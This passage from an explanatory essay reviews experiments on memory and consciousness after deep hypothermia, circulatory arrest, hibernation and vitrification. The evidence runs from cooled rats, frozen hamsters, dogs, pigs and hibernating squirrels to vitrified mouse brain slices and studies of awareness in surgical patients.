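So even a rat cooled close to freezing slowly deteriorates. McCullough's formula, which comes from surgical patients, gives a metabolic rate of about 5% of normal at 0 to 1 °C and a safe time without blood flow of 100 to 110 minutes. No rats recovered beyond roughly that time, though some of the agreement must be luck, since the formula is for human brains at much higher temperatures.

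For hours or days after revival, the survivors could not regulate their temperature, and they lost weight. Most recovered, and one rat went through the procedure ten times in 43 days.

These rats are better evidence than surgical patients in one respect, because Andjus gave them no anaesthetic drugs. They did breathe carbon dioxide at 15 to 16%, which is narcotic, but only while they were in the jar. Their brains were therefore silent during the hour in the ice mostly because of the cold and the lack of blood flow.

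The film shows Andjus recording the rats' heartbeat and breathing, but not their brain activity. Their neurons had almost certainly stopped firing, though. At 0 to 1 °C, their brains were far colder than the slices of rat cortex in which Volgushev and colleagues saw all firing stop, and they had received no fresh oxygen for most of an hour. Even the scattered firing that may persist in a patient with a flat EEG at 18 °C seems very unlikely in these rats.

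### Whether the rats remembered the maze

In 1955 and 1956, Andjus, Smith, Knöpfelmacher and Russell published experiments on the memory of revived rats. *Effects of natural deep hypothermia on cognitive abilities in mammals* (Hill, 2026) treats this work as the beginning of research on cognition after deep hypothermia. The experimenters trained rats to run a maze, then cooled one group to 0 to 1 °C and another to between 13.4 and 18.5 °C, and left a third group warm. They then tested all three groups on the same maze, followed by a series of new problems.

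The groups differed little in how well they remembered the maze, and none of the differences was statistically significant. A small experiment can easily miss a real difference, so the cold may still have harmed the memory. But if the cold had erased it, the coldest rats would have had to learn the maze from scratch and should have done far worse than the warm rats, provided the warm rats still remembered it.

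Rats cooled to 0 to 1 °C were significantly worse than the warm rats at solving new problems, while those cooled to between 13.4 and 18.5 °C were not. The damage more likely came from the last stage of cooling, the arrest or the rewarming than from the low oxygen in the jar, because the less severely cooled rats had presumably spent time in the jar too, and most of their hearts would have kept beating. The impairment shrank with time, and Andjus considered it temporary, though others noted that it could still be present several weeks later.

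Cold may spare stored memories but damage the ability to form new ones. This is plausible because a stored memory only has to last, while solving a problem needs many processes to work well together. A simpler explanation is that the new problems were harder than the maze. A slightly impaired rat might manage a familiar route but fail a difficult puzzle, even if its memory and its ability to learn had suffered equally.

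The maze results do not show what happens to a very recent memory, which the brain may not yet have stabilised. In 1963 Mrosovsky tested this by training rats to avoid a shock and cooling them soon afterwards. Each rat was in a box with an electrified floor. A light came on eight seconds before a shock, and the rat could avoid the shock by crossing to the other side. Once it had done so six times in a row, Mrosovsky returned it to its cage and began severe cooling 15 minutes later.

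Thirteen days later Mrosovsky trained the rats again. The cooled rats needed a median of 9.5 trials to reach six successes in a row, and the warm rats needed 11. Since the last six trials had to be successes, the typical cooled rat needed only three or four trials before them, which suggests that it remembered much of the task. The cooled rats also did as well as the others when he reversed the task, so that they had to stay put when the light came on. This was a kind of new learning, and they showed no sign of the trouble that Andjus's rats had with their problems. Mrosovsky thought the results might differ because the animals were motivated differently.

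Other experimenters, however, have caused amnesia by chilling rats soon after the rats learned to fear something. Some of those rats remembered again when the experimenters cooled them slightly, to 29–31 °C, before the test. The memory had evidently stayed in the brain, but the rats needed to be in something like their earlier bodily state to recall it. A revived animal that fails a memory test may therefore still have the memory but be unable to recall it.

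Cooling can also affect an animal's memory of what it learns afterward. *Anterograde memory loss induced by hypothermia in rats* (Morilak, 1983) examines anterograde amnesia, the loss of memories formed after a treatment. It notes that earlier experiments had not always distinguished a failure to learn from a failure to retain what was learned. Andjus's problem-solving tests have the same weakness, because a rat that forgets each step as it goes will appear unable to learn.

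### Hamsters with ice in their brains

To find out what happens below 0 °C, Smith used golden hamsters. She cooled them as Andjus cooled his rats, except that the hamsters kept breathing down to about 4.5 °C and their hearts stopped at about 3 °C. Hamsters can hibernate, which may explain the difference. She then immersed them in a bath of propylene glycol, an antifreeze, at −5 °C. Within ten minutes their deep body temperature was −0.6 °C, and it stayed there for the next hour while they gradually froze.

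The frozen hamster was so stiff that it could lie across a rack supported only at its head and tail, with a 100-gram weight on its abdomen. Lovelock and Smith found that in hamsters frozen for an hour, 40 to 50% of the body's water and 60% of the brain's had often turned to ice. Smith warmed the hamster right through with an electrical device and pumped air into its lungs. About 40 minutes later it was struggling to turn over, and an hour after that it was back in its cage, moving about normally and biting. It was healthy eight weeks later, apart from the loss of its outer ears to frostbite.

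About a quarter of the hamsters supercooled, meaning the water in their bodies stayed liquid below its freezing point. One of them recovered fully from −5.3 °C.

No hamster frozen for more than 70 minutes lived longer than a few days. After 170 minutes, some hearts still restarted and some animals breathed for a while, but after three hours none showed any sign of life.

Larger animals did worse. Smith partly froze 15 rabbits and two galagos, which are small primates, and revived them far enough to breathe. Some, including both galagos, sat up and moved around, but all died within about an hour, with bleeding in the stomach. Neutralising the stomach acid beforehand prevented the bleeding, but the rabbits still died within four hours and two more galagos died within a day. Monkeys that were cooled to 5 °C but not frozen recovered after an hour without breathing.

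A brain with 60% of its water frozen is very unlikely to have had any organised activity, so the hamsters are the most extreme cases in this literature of animals waking after a shutdown. They provide little evidence about whether memory survives, because Smith's signs of recovery were turning over, shivering, looking for food and biting, all of which a hamster could do without remembering anything.

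### Dogs that bled to cardiac arrest

Andjus and Smith's animals took hours to cool, but someone bleeding to death has only minutes. In 1988 a group at the University of Pittsburgh began developing a faster method in dogs. Peter Safar, an anaesthesiologist and a pioneer of CPR, led the group, which called its idea "suspended animation for delayed resuscitation". His colleague Tisherman later ran the trial of this idea in human trauma patients.

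*Novel Resuscitation from Lethal Hemorrhage* (Safar and Tisherman, 2002) describes a procedure in which researchers bled each dog over five minutes until its heart stopped. Two minutes later they began pumping salt water at 2 °C into the aorta through an artery in the groin, and continued until a probe at the eardrum read 10 °C. The dog then had no blood flow for one to two hours. A heart-lung machine rewarmed it and supported its circulation for two hours. The dog stayed on a ventilator until hour 20 and in intensive care until hour 72.

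The dogs had to receive the flush within about five minutes of losing their circulation. This fits the accidents, in which people who suffocate before they cool tend to do badly. Almost all the protection came from the cold. Safar, Tisherman, Behringer and colleagues (2000), in *Suspended Animation for Delayed Resuscitation from Prolonged Cardiac Arrest*, also tried 14 drugs in a room-temperature flush, and only the antioxidant Tempol helped.

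Dogs flushed with plain saline could recover completely from 90 minutes without blood flow, but results after 120 minutes were inconsistent. In 2001 and 2002 the group tried better solutions, some designed for preserving organs, and also tested dogs with other injuries.

| Arrest at about 10 °C | Dogs | Normal at 72 hours | Moderate disability | Severe disability | Coma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
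| 120 minutes, saline flush | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 120 minutes, improved solutions | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 minutes, saline flush, no other injury | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 minutes, saline flush, chest and abdominal injuries | 8 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Five normal dogs out of six after two hours is an impressive result. McCullough's formula gives a limit of about 47 minutes at 10 °C, so either dogs tolerate more than the formula predicts or its limit is too low in deep cold. The advantage over plain saline is less certain, because it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06) and most of the saline dogs came from earlier experiments. The dogs given the improved solutions did not have healthier brain tissue either. Their median damage score was 38, against 21 for the saline dogs, on a scale where anything above 40 is at least moderate damage, so a dog could seem normal despite some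 brain injury.

The injured dogs' brain tissue looked normal, but their blood did not clot properly, and in some of them the heart, lungs or kidneys failed. This result is discouraging for trauma patients, but it doesn't suggest that the arrest itself destroyed the dogs' brains.

The researchers killed nearly all the dogs at three or four days to examine their brains, which left no time to test memory. "Normal" in the table refers to the dog's general functioning and a neurological examination. Two dogs lived longer and had normal cognitive function at two months, which shows that they could think and behave like other dogs, but not that they remembered anything from before the arrest. The group judged the dogs by behaviour and brain tissue, not by electrical recordings, so the brain's electrical silence at 10 °C without blood flow is again an inference, though a very safe one.

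In *Resuscitating Hypothermic Dogs after 2 Hours of Circulatory Arrest Below 6°C* (2003), experimenters replaced the blood of nine dogs with a clear fluid, then stopped their circulation for two hours at 2 to 4 °C. *Suspended animation*, a page on LITFL, a website for emergency doctors, summarises a 2018 review of 20 studies in which 327 animals were cooled to 20 °C or below after severe bleeding. Cooling improved survival in 19 of the studies.

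### Pigs that knew which box held the food

Alam, Bowyer and colleagues (2002) came closest to the ideal test of retention in a large animal, in *Learning and memory is preserved after induced asanguineous hyperkalemic hypothermic arrest*. They taught pigs weighing 45 to 57 kilograms to get food from colour-coded boxes. They then cut the aorta in the chest, causing otherwise fatal bleeding, and pumped in an organ-preservation solution at 4 °C. The solution's potassium concentration was about 14 times the upper limit of the normal range in blood, enough to stop the heart. When the pigs' core temperature reached 10 °C, the researchers held it there for an hour while they repaired the wound, then revived the pigs and watched them for six weeks.

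All the pigs that learned the task before the operation and were tested afterwards remembered it completely. Other pigs had the same operation without any training, then learned the task as well as 15 control pigs did. Alam and colleagues tested retention and new learning on the same task, so its difficulty can't explain a difference between the two, whereas it might for Andjus's rats.

Very few pigs took the memory test. Alam and colleagues operated on nine pigs, four trained beforehand and five untrained. Only seven survived, so as few as two trained pigs may have been left to test. Still, one pig that picks the right boxes after an hour at 10 °C is enough to show that a memory can survive such cooling.

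In a second experiment, the researchers cut an artery and a vein in the pelvis of 15 pigs and left them in shock for 15, 30 or 60 minutes before cooling them. Survival was 80% after 15 minutes of shock, 60% after 30 minutes and 80% after 60 minutes. All the survivors were neurologically intact and learned normally, except one that had been in shock for 60 minutes.

These pigs' hearts had stopped, but their circulation had not stopped completely. A pump kept a slow flow of cold fluid moving during the hour at 10 °C, so their brains were better supplied than those of the Pittsburgh dogs. Alam and colleagues mention no EEG in the summary of their results. Every EEG in Stecker's surgical patients was flat below 12.5 °C, so the pigs' brains were probably silent too, though a few scattered neurons may still have been able to fire at 10 °C.

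### Rats on a heart-lung machine

More recent rat experiments imitate heart surgery, using a miniature heart-lung machine and a planned arrest. In a 2007 study cited by *Neurologic Recovery after Prolonged Circulatory Arrest in Surgery for Aortic Dissection*, Drabek, Fisk, Dixon and colleagues reported that prolonged deep hypothermic circulatory arrest in rats "can be achieved without cognitive deficits". This suggests that rats can think and learn well after an arrest, but it doesn't by itself show that they remember what they learned before it.

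*Neurologic outcome after cardiopulmonary bypass* reports less encouraging results. The experimenters cooled 34 rats to between 16 and 18 °C and stopped their circulation for 0 to 105 minutes. Over the next 14 days they tested the rats' behaviour on a board with holes to explore. Survival, neurological condition and cognitive function were worse after longer arrests. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since a rat may come through one length of arrest unharmed and not another. But this also means that experimenters can find arrest harmless by choosing a short enough one.

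Results can also depend on how long after the arrest the animals are tested. In *Reduced long-term memory in a rat model of 8 minutes ventricular fibrillation* (2016), Weihs, Warenits and colleagues stopped rats' hearts for eight minutes without deep cooling. Afterwards the rats learned a water maze normally, but a week later they remembered it less well than they should have, an impairment that testing only learning would have missed.

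Very young animals seem to survive cooling unusually well. Hill reports that white-footed mice up to ten days old, cooled to between 2 and 7 °C for two or three hours, often stop breathing, and nearly all recover once they are warm. Researchers have tested three species, after weaning or as adults, for mental effects of such chilling in infancy. They found harm only in laboratory rats chilled on the first day of life, which later learned their way around more slowly. Again, this is evidence about learning rather than memory, as a newborn has very little to remember.

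### From a remembered maze to a silent brain

Rats that had learned a maze and then spent an hour at 0 to 1 °C ran it about as well as rats that had stayed warm, although no one retrained them during rewarming. The cooling would have erased the memory if it had consisted of continuing brain activity, so the memory did not depend on such activity. This fits the idea that the connections between neurons store it.

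A critic could question whether the activity stopped, because nobody seems to have recorded from the brains of these rats. But if memory needs continuous activity, the rats' neurons would have to have kept firing in an organised pattern at a temperature where rat neurons in a dish can't fire at all. Continued firing is a little more plausible in the pigs at 10 °C, but a few neurons firing without working synapses could not pass a pattern from one to the next.

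The maze test may also not measure memory. Rats might find their way partly by smell, or by a general habit such as keeping to the walls, in which case cooled and warm rats would do equally well whether or not they remembered the route. Comparing trained rats with untrained ones would rule this out. Mrosovsky's experiments with rats and Alam's with pigs make the objection less plausible, because an animal has to learn that a light warns of a shock or that a colour marks a box.

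As in the surgical patients, metabolism never stopped completely. Even in the coldest rats it fell only to perhaps a twentieth of its normal rate, so all of these experiments are consistent with a theory that memory, or the capacity for consciousness, depends on some slow chemical upkeep.

The maze tests also don't show whether a rat experienced anything while under the ice, because it would take the same turns either way.

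## Hibernating animals and brain tissue brought to a halt

In most of the patients and animals described so far, the brain fell silent and lost its blood supply within about an hour of each other, so it is hard to tell what silence alone does. Hibernating mammals are a useful comparison because their brains stay cold and almost silent for days while blood keeps flowing. Experimenters have also cooled pieces of brain further than any surgeon has cooled a patient, until all the chemistry in them stopped.

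### The brain in torpor

Torpor is the cold, inactive state in which hibernators spend most of the winter. Many cool to 10 °C or below and later rewarm without help. A ground squirrel typically spends a week or more in torpor, warms up for less than a day, then cools again. Daan and colleagues, whose work Hill cites, found that the squirrels sleep during these warm spells.

EEG recordings show very little activity in a hibernating brain, and in deep torpor the trace is nearly flat. Some signalling may continue deeper in the brain, though. *Extreme Neuroplasticity of Hippocampal CA1 Pyramidal Neurons in Hibernating Mammalian Species* (Horowitz and Horwitz, 2019) discusses a proposal that the hippocampus prolongs torpor by signalling to the brainstem. When experimenters infused histamine into the hippocampi of hibernating ground squirrels, the animals stayed in torpor longer. This evidence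 is indirect, and nobody has traced the whole pathway. But a squirrel has to start its own rewarming, so some part of its nervous system must still be working.

Beauvieux, Werner and colleagues (2026) report in *Memory on ice* that a hibernator's metabolic rate can fall to 1% of normal. McCullough's formula gives about 7% for a brain at 5 °C, so hibernators probably slow their metabolism by other means as well as by getting cold. The comparison is rough because the 1% is for a whole animal and the formula comes from human brains. Blood flow to the brain falls too, but Hill reports that hibernators keep using oxygen steadily. Their cells therefore avoid the energy failure that threatens a patient whose circulation has stopped.

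Synapses change a good deal during hibernation. Important neurons in the hippocampus shrink and lose dendritic spines, and the mix of spine types changes, but the neurons recover when the animal warms up. Popov and colleagues found a similar reversible loss of spines in cooled rats, so it doesn't happen only in hibernators. Xie and colleagues saw little change in mouse spines at 22 °C, perhaps because that was not cold enough.

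If connections between neurons store memories, an animal that loses some of those connections every time it cools might be expected to lose memories too. Bullmann and colleagues tested this in golden hamsters, whose hippocampal spines also regress in torpor. The hamsters learned a route through 16 connected chambers to a food reward, and three months of hibernation did not affect their memory of it. Perhaps the surviving spines were enough to hold the memory, or the lost ones grew back in the same places. The maze result can't distinguish these possibilities, but it shows that a memory can outlast a temporary loss of spines.

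### What hibernators remember in spring

The hamsters are one case, but hibernators do not always remember. Hill counted eight experiments in which animals did as well after hibernation as before and five in which they did worse. The table lists some of these experiments, with the newer one by Beauvieux and colleagues in the last row.

| Animal | What it learned before winter | Result after hibernation |
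|---|---|---|
| European ground squirrel | A route through a maze of tubes | Worse than squirrels kept warm |
| European ground squirrel | Pushing a lever to get food | Worse than squirrels kept warm |
| European ground squirrel | Which squirrels it knew | Remembered |
| Belding's ground squirrel | Which squirrels it knew, by smell | Forgotten |
| Alpine marmot | Two actions that produced food | Remembered |
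| Greater mouse-eared bat | Which of three options in a maze led to food | Remembered after 10 weeks |
| Bechstein's bat, in the wild | Which markers identified usable nest boxes | Forgotten, but soon relearned |
| Golden hamster | A route through 16 chambers | Remembered after 3 months |
| Columbian ground squirrel, in the wild | A maze with one exit | Left much faster than untrained squirrels after 9 months |

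Millesi and colleagues (2001) did the experiments on European ground squirrels after noticing that squirrels at their field site behaved differently towards people after hibernation. By late summer, squirrels that were used to people ran less than 2 metres from them and often begged for food. After a winter's hibernation, they ran at least 14 metres. The researchers trained captive squirrels on the maze and the lever, then let half of them hibernate and kept the rest too warm to do so. The hibernators did clearly worse on both tasks, even though the researchers waited four weeks after hibernation to test them. These squirrels then relearned both tasks fully.

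Ruczynski and Siemers (2011) found the opposite in the mouse-eared bats, which still chose the rewarded option after ten weeks of hibernation. Wild squirrels also appear to remember after hibernation. Beauvieux and colleagues put ten Columbian ground squirrels through a maze that opened onto their own colony, once a day for ten trials. The following year, about 30 days after the squirrels emerged from hibernation, they were tested again alongside eight untrained squirrels. On the first trial, the trained squirrels got out in about 17 seconds and the untrained ones in about 736.

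That comparison probably exaggerates how well they remembered the route. The trained squirrels had taken about 243 seconds on their first attempt the year before, a third of the time the new squirrels took, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Timing also started when the door opened, so it included any time a frightened animal might have spent in the box. One untrained squirrel never left the box on the first trial.

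Wrong turns are a better test of whether the squirrels knew the way, but the evidence from them is weaker. The untrained squirrels entered about 1.7 times as many dead ends as the trained ones, but this difference could be due to chance. The trained squirrels did not make significantly fewer errors than on their own first attempt, and they made more than at the end of the previous year's trials. They may have remembered mainly that the box had a way out and that it led home. That memory lasted nine months, but it is less detailed than a map of the maze.

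The time between waking and testing can't explain why Millesi's squirrels forgot and these remembered, because both teams waited about four weeks. It might explain some other results. Chipmunks that had hibernated the most seemed less familiar with an arena than those that had hibernated little, but the researchers suspected such effects wear off within a day or two.

The kind of memory may matter more. Millesi's squirrels forgot the maze and the lever but remembered their companions, and Millesi and colleagues suggest that different neural pathways support these abilities. But the Belding's ground squirrels could no longer tell familiar squirrels from strangers, so social memory does not always survive either. (They could still tell littermates from unrelated squirrels, though they might have done this by comparing the smells with their own.)

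Some of the memory losses may be ordinary forgetting. Beauvieux and colleagues cite a study of grey mouse lemurs in which females that hibernated and males that did not both remembered less after the winter. Without the males for comparison, the researchers could easily have blamed hibernation. The losses in wild Bechstein's bats could also be ordinary forgetting, since no comparable bats stayed awake all winter. Millesi's experiments avoid this problem because they included a group kept warm.

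An animal may also have kept the memory but be unable to retrieve it, like the amnesic rats that remembered again when experimenters cooled them slightly. Relearning could help settle this, because an animal that still has the memory should relearn faster than it first learned. But nearly every team has used a different species and test, and Hill notes that nobody has designed a study to resolve an ambiguity in an earlier one.

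Hibernation may not be necessary for this kind of retention. In *The effect of brumation on memory retention* (2017), Wilkinson, Hloch and colleagues taught 12 fire salamanders to choose the correct arm of a T-shaped maze, then put half of them into winter dormancy for 100 days. According to Hill's summary, the dormant salamanders were at 4 °C and lost none of their memory of the task.

So a learned memory can survive a winter in which the brain is nearly silent most of the time, although the European ground squirrels show that it may not. But Columbian ground squirrels, which spend 90 to 95% of a nine-month hibernation in torpor, still have two to four weeks of warm brain activity scattered through the season. The brain could use those periods to repair synapses and perhaps strengthen memories. Hibernators have also evolved to withstand the cold, so we can't infer from their success how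 well a human brain would do.

### Cooling to a glass

Some chemical activity continued in all of these animals, so a sceptic could still argue that the mind depends on a process that never fully stopped. To test this, an experimenter has to stop all of this activity and then restart it.

Freezing can stop all activity in brain tissue, but ice does a lot of damage. McKenzie, Thorn and colleagues (2024), in *Cryopreservation of brain cell structure*, explain that growing ice crystals push tissue aside, rupture membranes and draw water out of cells, which leaves the remaining salts concentrated enough to damage proteins. After thawing, badly frozen tissue looks like a sponge or Swiss cheese under a microscope.

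Vitrification avoids this by turning the water into a glass. As a liquid cools, its molecules move more slowly. If they slow down enough before they can line up into crystals, the liquid becomes solid with its molecules still disordered, as in window glass. The molecules then stay where they are, and the reactions that sustain or destroy a cell stop.

Extremely fast cooling alone can vitrify tissue, but only in very thin samples, because heat escapes too slowly from the middle of anything thicker. For thicker tissue, experimenters replace much of the water with cryoprotectants, antifreeze chemicals that hinder ice formation. These chemicals are toxic at the concentrations required. Experimenters also have to rewarm the tissue quickly, because ice can form during rewarming.

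### Frozen cat brains and vitrified worms

Isamu Suda and colleagues at Kobe University made the most famous early attempt to restart a frozen brain. In 1966 they reported that they had filled cats' brains with a glycerol solution, removed them, stored them at −20 °C and then warmed them to body temperature. They recorded an EEG from the revived brains. In *Cryopreservation of the Brain*, a review for a cryonics magazine, Phaedra (2013) reports that Suda's experiments used about 15% glycerol, temperatures as low as −90 °C and storage times from five days to more than seven years. Activity was generally better after short storage at the warmer temperatures.

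In *The Suda Experiment*, published in another cryonics periodical the following January, Karow (1967) raised several objections. Suda's team had not reported what proportion of the brains revived, so readers could not tell whether the method was reliable or had worked a few times by luck. The team also had not published cooling curves, which would have helped to prove that the brains had frozen. Karow's main worry was that disorganised activity in a badly damaged brain can produce an EEG. He pointed out that a heart frozen to −70 °C can produce electrical signals after thawing even though it does not beat.

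He suggested freezing a whole head, with some nerve and muscle attached, and checking whether the pupils shrank in bright light after rewarming. A pupil response would have been better evidence of organised function, but not evidence of consciousness, because pupils can react to light in deeply comatose people.

The brains Suda froze had probably not stopped completely either. At −20 °C, a glycerol solution as weak as 15% forms ice but leaves some liquid between the crystals, where slow reactions can continue. Later work has shown that freezing destroys many synaptic connections, so Suda's EEG probably did not come from an intact network.

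The only evidence that an animal can keep a memory through vitrification comes from a roundworm about a millimetre long. Vita-More and Barranco (2015), in *Persistence of Long-Term Memory in Vitrified and Revived Caenorhabditis elegans*, exposed newly hatched worms to the almond-like smell of benzaldehyde. Early exposure changes how a worm responds to the smell for the rest of its life. They vitrified the worms at the next larval stage, revived them, and observed how they moved in response to the smell as adults. The worms still showed the effect of the early exposure.

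This result is remarkable because it seems to show a whole animal stopping, starting again and keeping something it had learned. But it needs repeating. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (2026), which shares an author with the worm study, acknowledges that no independent group has replicated it. The worm also has only about 300 neurons, compared with roughly 86 billion in a human brain. Its memory of a smell might be a lasting chemical change in a few cells, which could be much easier to preserve than the pattern of connections that stores a person's memories.

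### Mouse brain tissue that worked again

In March 2026, researchers in Erlangen, Germany, restarted adult mouse brain tissue after vitrifying it (German, Akdaş and colleagues, *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*). They cut the brains into slices 0.35 millimetres thick that contained the hippocampus, and soaked the slices in increasing concentrations of cryoprotectant, up to 59%. They then put the slices on a copper cylinder cooled by liquid nitrogen to −196 °C, which cooled them at an estimated 130 °C a second. Slices stayed glossy and transparent if they vitrified well, but turned dull if ice formed.

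After ten minutes to seven days, the researchers rewarmed the slices at an estimated 80 °C a second and washed out the chemicals. The neurons produced signals again without stimulation, and small synaptic events occurred as often as in fresh slices. Under an electron microscope, the synapses looked normal after a few hours.

The vitrified slices used about 24% less oxygen than fresh ones. Slices exposed to the same antifreeze chemicals but not vitrified used about 22% less, and the two groups did not differ significantly. So the antifreeze did most of this damage, and stopping the tissue completely added little or no measurable damage.

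German and colleagues also tested long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in a synapse's strength after intense stimulation, which neuroscientists regard as an important mechanism of learning. Synapses in the vitrified slices could still strengthen, though not quite normally. In one pathway, stimulation strengthened the response by 58% in fresh slices and 38% in vitrified ones, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). In another, it strengthened the response by 25% in fresh slices and 48% in vitrified ones.

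The team then tried whole brains, left in the skulls of dead mice. This was much harder because they had to deliver the cryoprotectant through the blood vessels. Water leaves the brain more easily than the cryoprotectant enters it, so in early attempts the brains dried out and shrank to less than half their normal mass. Alternating the cryoprotectant with a weaker solution kept them at about 70% of normal mass. The researchers stored the brains at −140 °C for one to eight days, rewarmed them, and tested slices of the hippocampus. Synapses in these slices could again strengthen by a normal amount.

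Only one attempt in three gave usable slices, however, and the team excluded brains with no detectable electrical activity. They acknowledge that their results may therefore be a best case. They also tested slices rather than the whole brain, so there is no evidence that its regions could work together again. Slices deteriorate within 10 to 15 hours, which is too soon to detect any slower damage.

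No electrical or chemical process could have continued in the slices during storage, because their molecules had stopped moving, yet the neurons began signalling again once they were warm. At least in this tissue, the physical structure was enough to restart the activity, which answers one of the sceptic's objections.

Long-term potentiation after rewarming shows that synapses can still strengthen, but not that they have kept the changes made by earlier learning. The tests of surgical patients have the same gap. In 2013, Phaedra suggested a way to close it. Training an animal on a task that depends on the hippocampus changes how some hippocampal neurons behave after they fire, so researchers could train animals, vitrify their brains and look for that change after rewarming. German and colleagues did not use trained mice.

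Human tissue has since given similar results. *Cryopreservation of human cortical organoids using vitrification*, published in September 2026, reports that organoids, which are clumps of human brain cells grown in the laboratory, showed much the same electrical activity after vitrification as organoids that had never been vitrified. Preliminary evidence suggests that vitrified organoids can be stored for more than a year. Organoids have no memories to test, so these results do not show whether memory survives vitrification.

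As of late 2026, nobody appears to have revived a whole mammal after vitrification, except as an embryo too young to have a brain. Nautilus dates the first vitrified mouse embryos to 1985 and reports that in 2023 rat kidneys became the first vitrified organs to keep working normally after a transplant. A whole body is far more difficult because every organ must absorb enough cryoprotectant and then warm evenly, without cracking or forming ice. German told BBC Science Focus that the mouse study was "not a demonstration of whole-organism cryostasis". Smith's half-frozen hamsters came closest, but much of the water in their bodies had stayed liquid.

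### Pig brains four hours after death

Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues at Yale tried to restart whole brains that had not been cooled to protect them (*Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours postmortem*, 2019). They used brains (32, according to ScienceAlert) from pigs that had died at a food-processing plant. Four hours after death, the researchers connected some of the brains to a machine that pumped in an oxygen-carrying solution at 37 °C for six hours. They compared these with brains that received a simpler solution or none.

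The tissue broke down without the full solution, but with it the cells kept their shape and used oxygen and fuel. The blood vessels widened in response to a drug that normally widens them, and immune cells in the brain responded to a challenge. The team also recorded spontaneous activity at synapses, but *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* (2025) notes that this came from a small number of neurons studied outside the brain.

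Warm brains begin to suffer damage after a few minutes without blood, so it is surprising that so much still worked after four hours. Evidently, many cells survive long after the brain stops functioning. This is consistent with the recoveries from accidental hypothermia, but it is not evidence that a person could recover after four hours without circulation if the brain stayed warm.

The Yale team did not want the pigs to become conscious, so they kept anaesthetics ready and were prepared to cool the brains if signs of consciousness appeared, according to Scientific American's *Brain Restoration System Explores Hazy Territory between Being Dead or Alive*. Electrodes on the surface of the brains detected no coordinated, brain-wide activity. Vrselja told Medical News Today that "this is not a living brain" by the clinical definition, though its cells were active.

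*The Neurology of Death and the Dying Brain* (2020) concludes that the lack of this activity ruled out a recovery of consciousness. That is very likely right, even though surface electrodes can miss deeper activity, because the researchers found no sign that the brain's regions were communicating. It is less clear whether the brains had lost the capacity for consciousness, because the solution contained a drug that dampens the firing of neurons and may have partly caused the lack of activity. *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury* (2024) reports experiments, some on isolated brains, in which a working liver helped protect the cortex's electrical activity after cardiac arrest. Some activity may therefore be recoverable under better conditions, but it would not be enough to show consciousness, since electrical activity is also present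 in deep anaesthesia and in many comas.

Working synapses are only part of what a conscious brain needs. The Yale brains and the vitrified slices had some working parts, but no one observed those parts working together as they do in an awake animal. A ground squirrel that emerges in spring and runs from a stranger is much better evidence that consciousness has returned.

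## Whether anything is experienced during the silence

A squirrel that runs from a stranger in spring is conscious again, but that doesn't show whether it experienced anything while hibernating in January. People can at least describe what they remember. A few research teams have questioned surgical patients about the period when their circulation was stopped, and one team also looked for signs of consciousness during the arrest. The most famous evidence is older and comes from one patient, whom surgeons cooled to about 15 °C in 1991.

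### Three fruits

Sam Parnia, whose laboratory ran the study by Ross and colleagues, also studies people whose hearts stop without warning. Most of them die, so he can interview only a few. NYU Langone Health's *Conscious Awareness During Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest* explains that surgical patients are useful to study because their condition resembles clinical death, but doctors control it closely and nearly all of the patients survive.

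Ross and colleagues tested 36 patients, whose lowest temperatures averaged 19.7 °C, with methods from the AWARE studies of ordinary cardiac arrest. Headphones played the names of three fruits while a tablet displayed one of ten pictures. The words began five minutes after circulation stopped and repeated every five minutes for up to 40 minutes. At interviews, typically six days after surgery, nobody remembered the picture or the words, though three of the 35 patients named the right fruits.

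Three correct answers might be luck. The study had no control group, so we don't know how often people who had heard nothing would say apple, pear and banana. If 5% would, there is about a 25% chance that three or more out of 35 would give that answer. If 10% would, the chance is 69%, and if 1% would, it is about half a percent. The result would be surprising only if hardly anyone named those fruits without hearing them.

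The tablet also worked properly for only 29 of the 36 patients, so a few of those interviewed may never have heard the words. Others may have heard some repetitions after their blood flow had returned, because 40 minutes is longer than many arrests. Ross and colleagues cite studies in which 2 to 12% of patients showed implicit learning under ordinary anaesthesia. Three out of 35 is about 9%, so even if the learning was real, it might have had nothing to do with circulatory arrest.

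The pictures could have provided a better test. Interviewers asked patients which of the ten pictures they preferred, and a patient who had registered nothing would choose the right one about a tenth of the time. But Ross and colleagues report only the fruit answers as possible signs of learning. Patients were unlikely to have seen the pictures anyway, since surgical teams normally keep an anaesthetised patient's eyes closed.

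Most of these problems would be easy to fix. Researchers could play each patient a different, randomly chosen set of unusual words, such as "quince, lychee, fig", and ask the same question of patients who had heard none. If several patients named the words they had been played, luck would be a poor explanation.

### Slow waves in a flat recording

The team also fitted all 36 patients with a strip of EEG sensors across the forehead. Only nine recordings were usable, mostly because files failed to transfer. In the five minutes before the circulation stopped, eight of the nine were flat, and the ninth showed theta waves, which come at about four to eight a second. While the circulation was stopped, the theta waves disappeared, and three of the eight flat recordings showed delta waves, which are slower. All nine recordings were flat for the first five minutes after blood flow resumed.

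Each of the three brains had oxygen before the arrest but produced no detectable activity. Oddly, each then seemed to become active when it lost its oxygen supply, and fell silent again when the oxygen returned. Cold and drugs had presumably caused the initial silence, and neither would have changed much when the pump stopped.

The waves may not have come from the brain. An electrode picks up any slow change of voltage at the skin, which a tug on a wire or someone moving the patient's head can cause. These artefacts are easy to mistake for brain activity when the rest of the trace is flat. The neurophysiologist who read the recordings noted artefact in three of the nine, including one of the three with delta waves, though in that recording the artefact came before the arrest.

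The waves might still be real. Kroeger and colleagues found that activity returned to a flat EEG in cats as anaesthesia deepened, so a scalp recording can show more activity as the brain's condition worsens. But those cats were warm and had normal blood flow. Recording from the whole head would help show whether the waves came from the brain, because a real wave should spread across neighbouring electrodes in a plausible pattern, while a loose wire usually affects only one.

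If the waves were real, they would be compatible with consciousness but weak evidence for it. Delta waves are typical of deep sleep, and Ross and colleagues compare their recordings to those of sleeping people. People woken from deep sleep often report nothing, although some report dreams. Real waves would also mean that these three brains were not silent. Anything the patients experienced during the arrest might then have depended on the activity that produced the waves, so their case would not show that experience can continue without brain activity.

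The recordings also have little connection with the interviews. Of the three patients who named the fruits, one had delta waves and the other two had no usable EEG. None of the patients who remembered something from around the time of the operation had a usable EEG either.

### What patients remember

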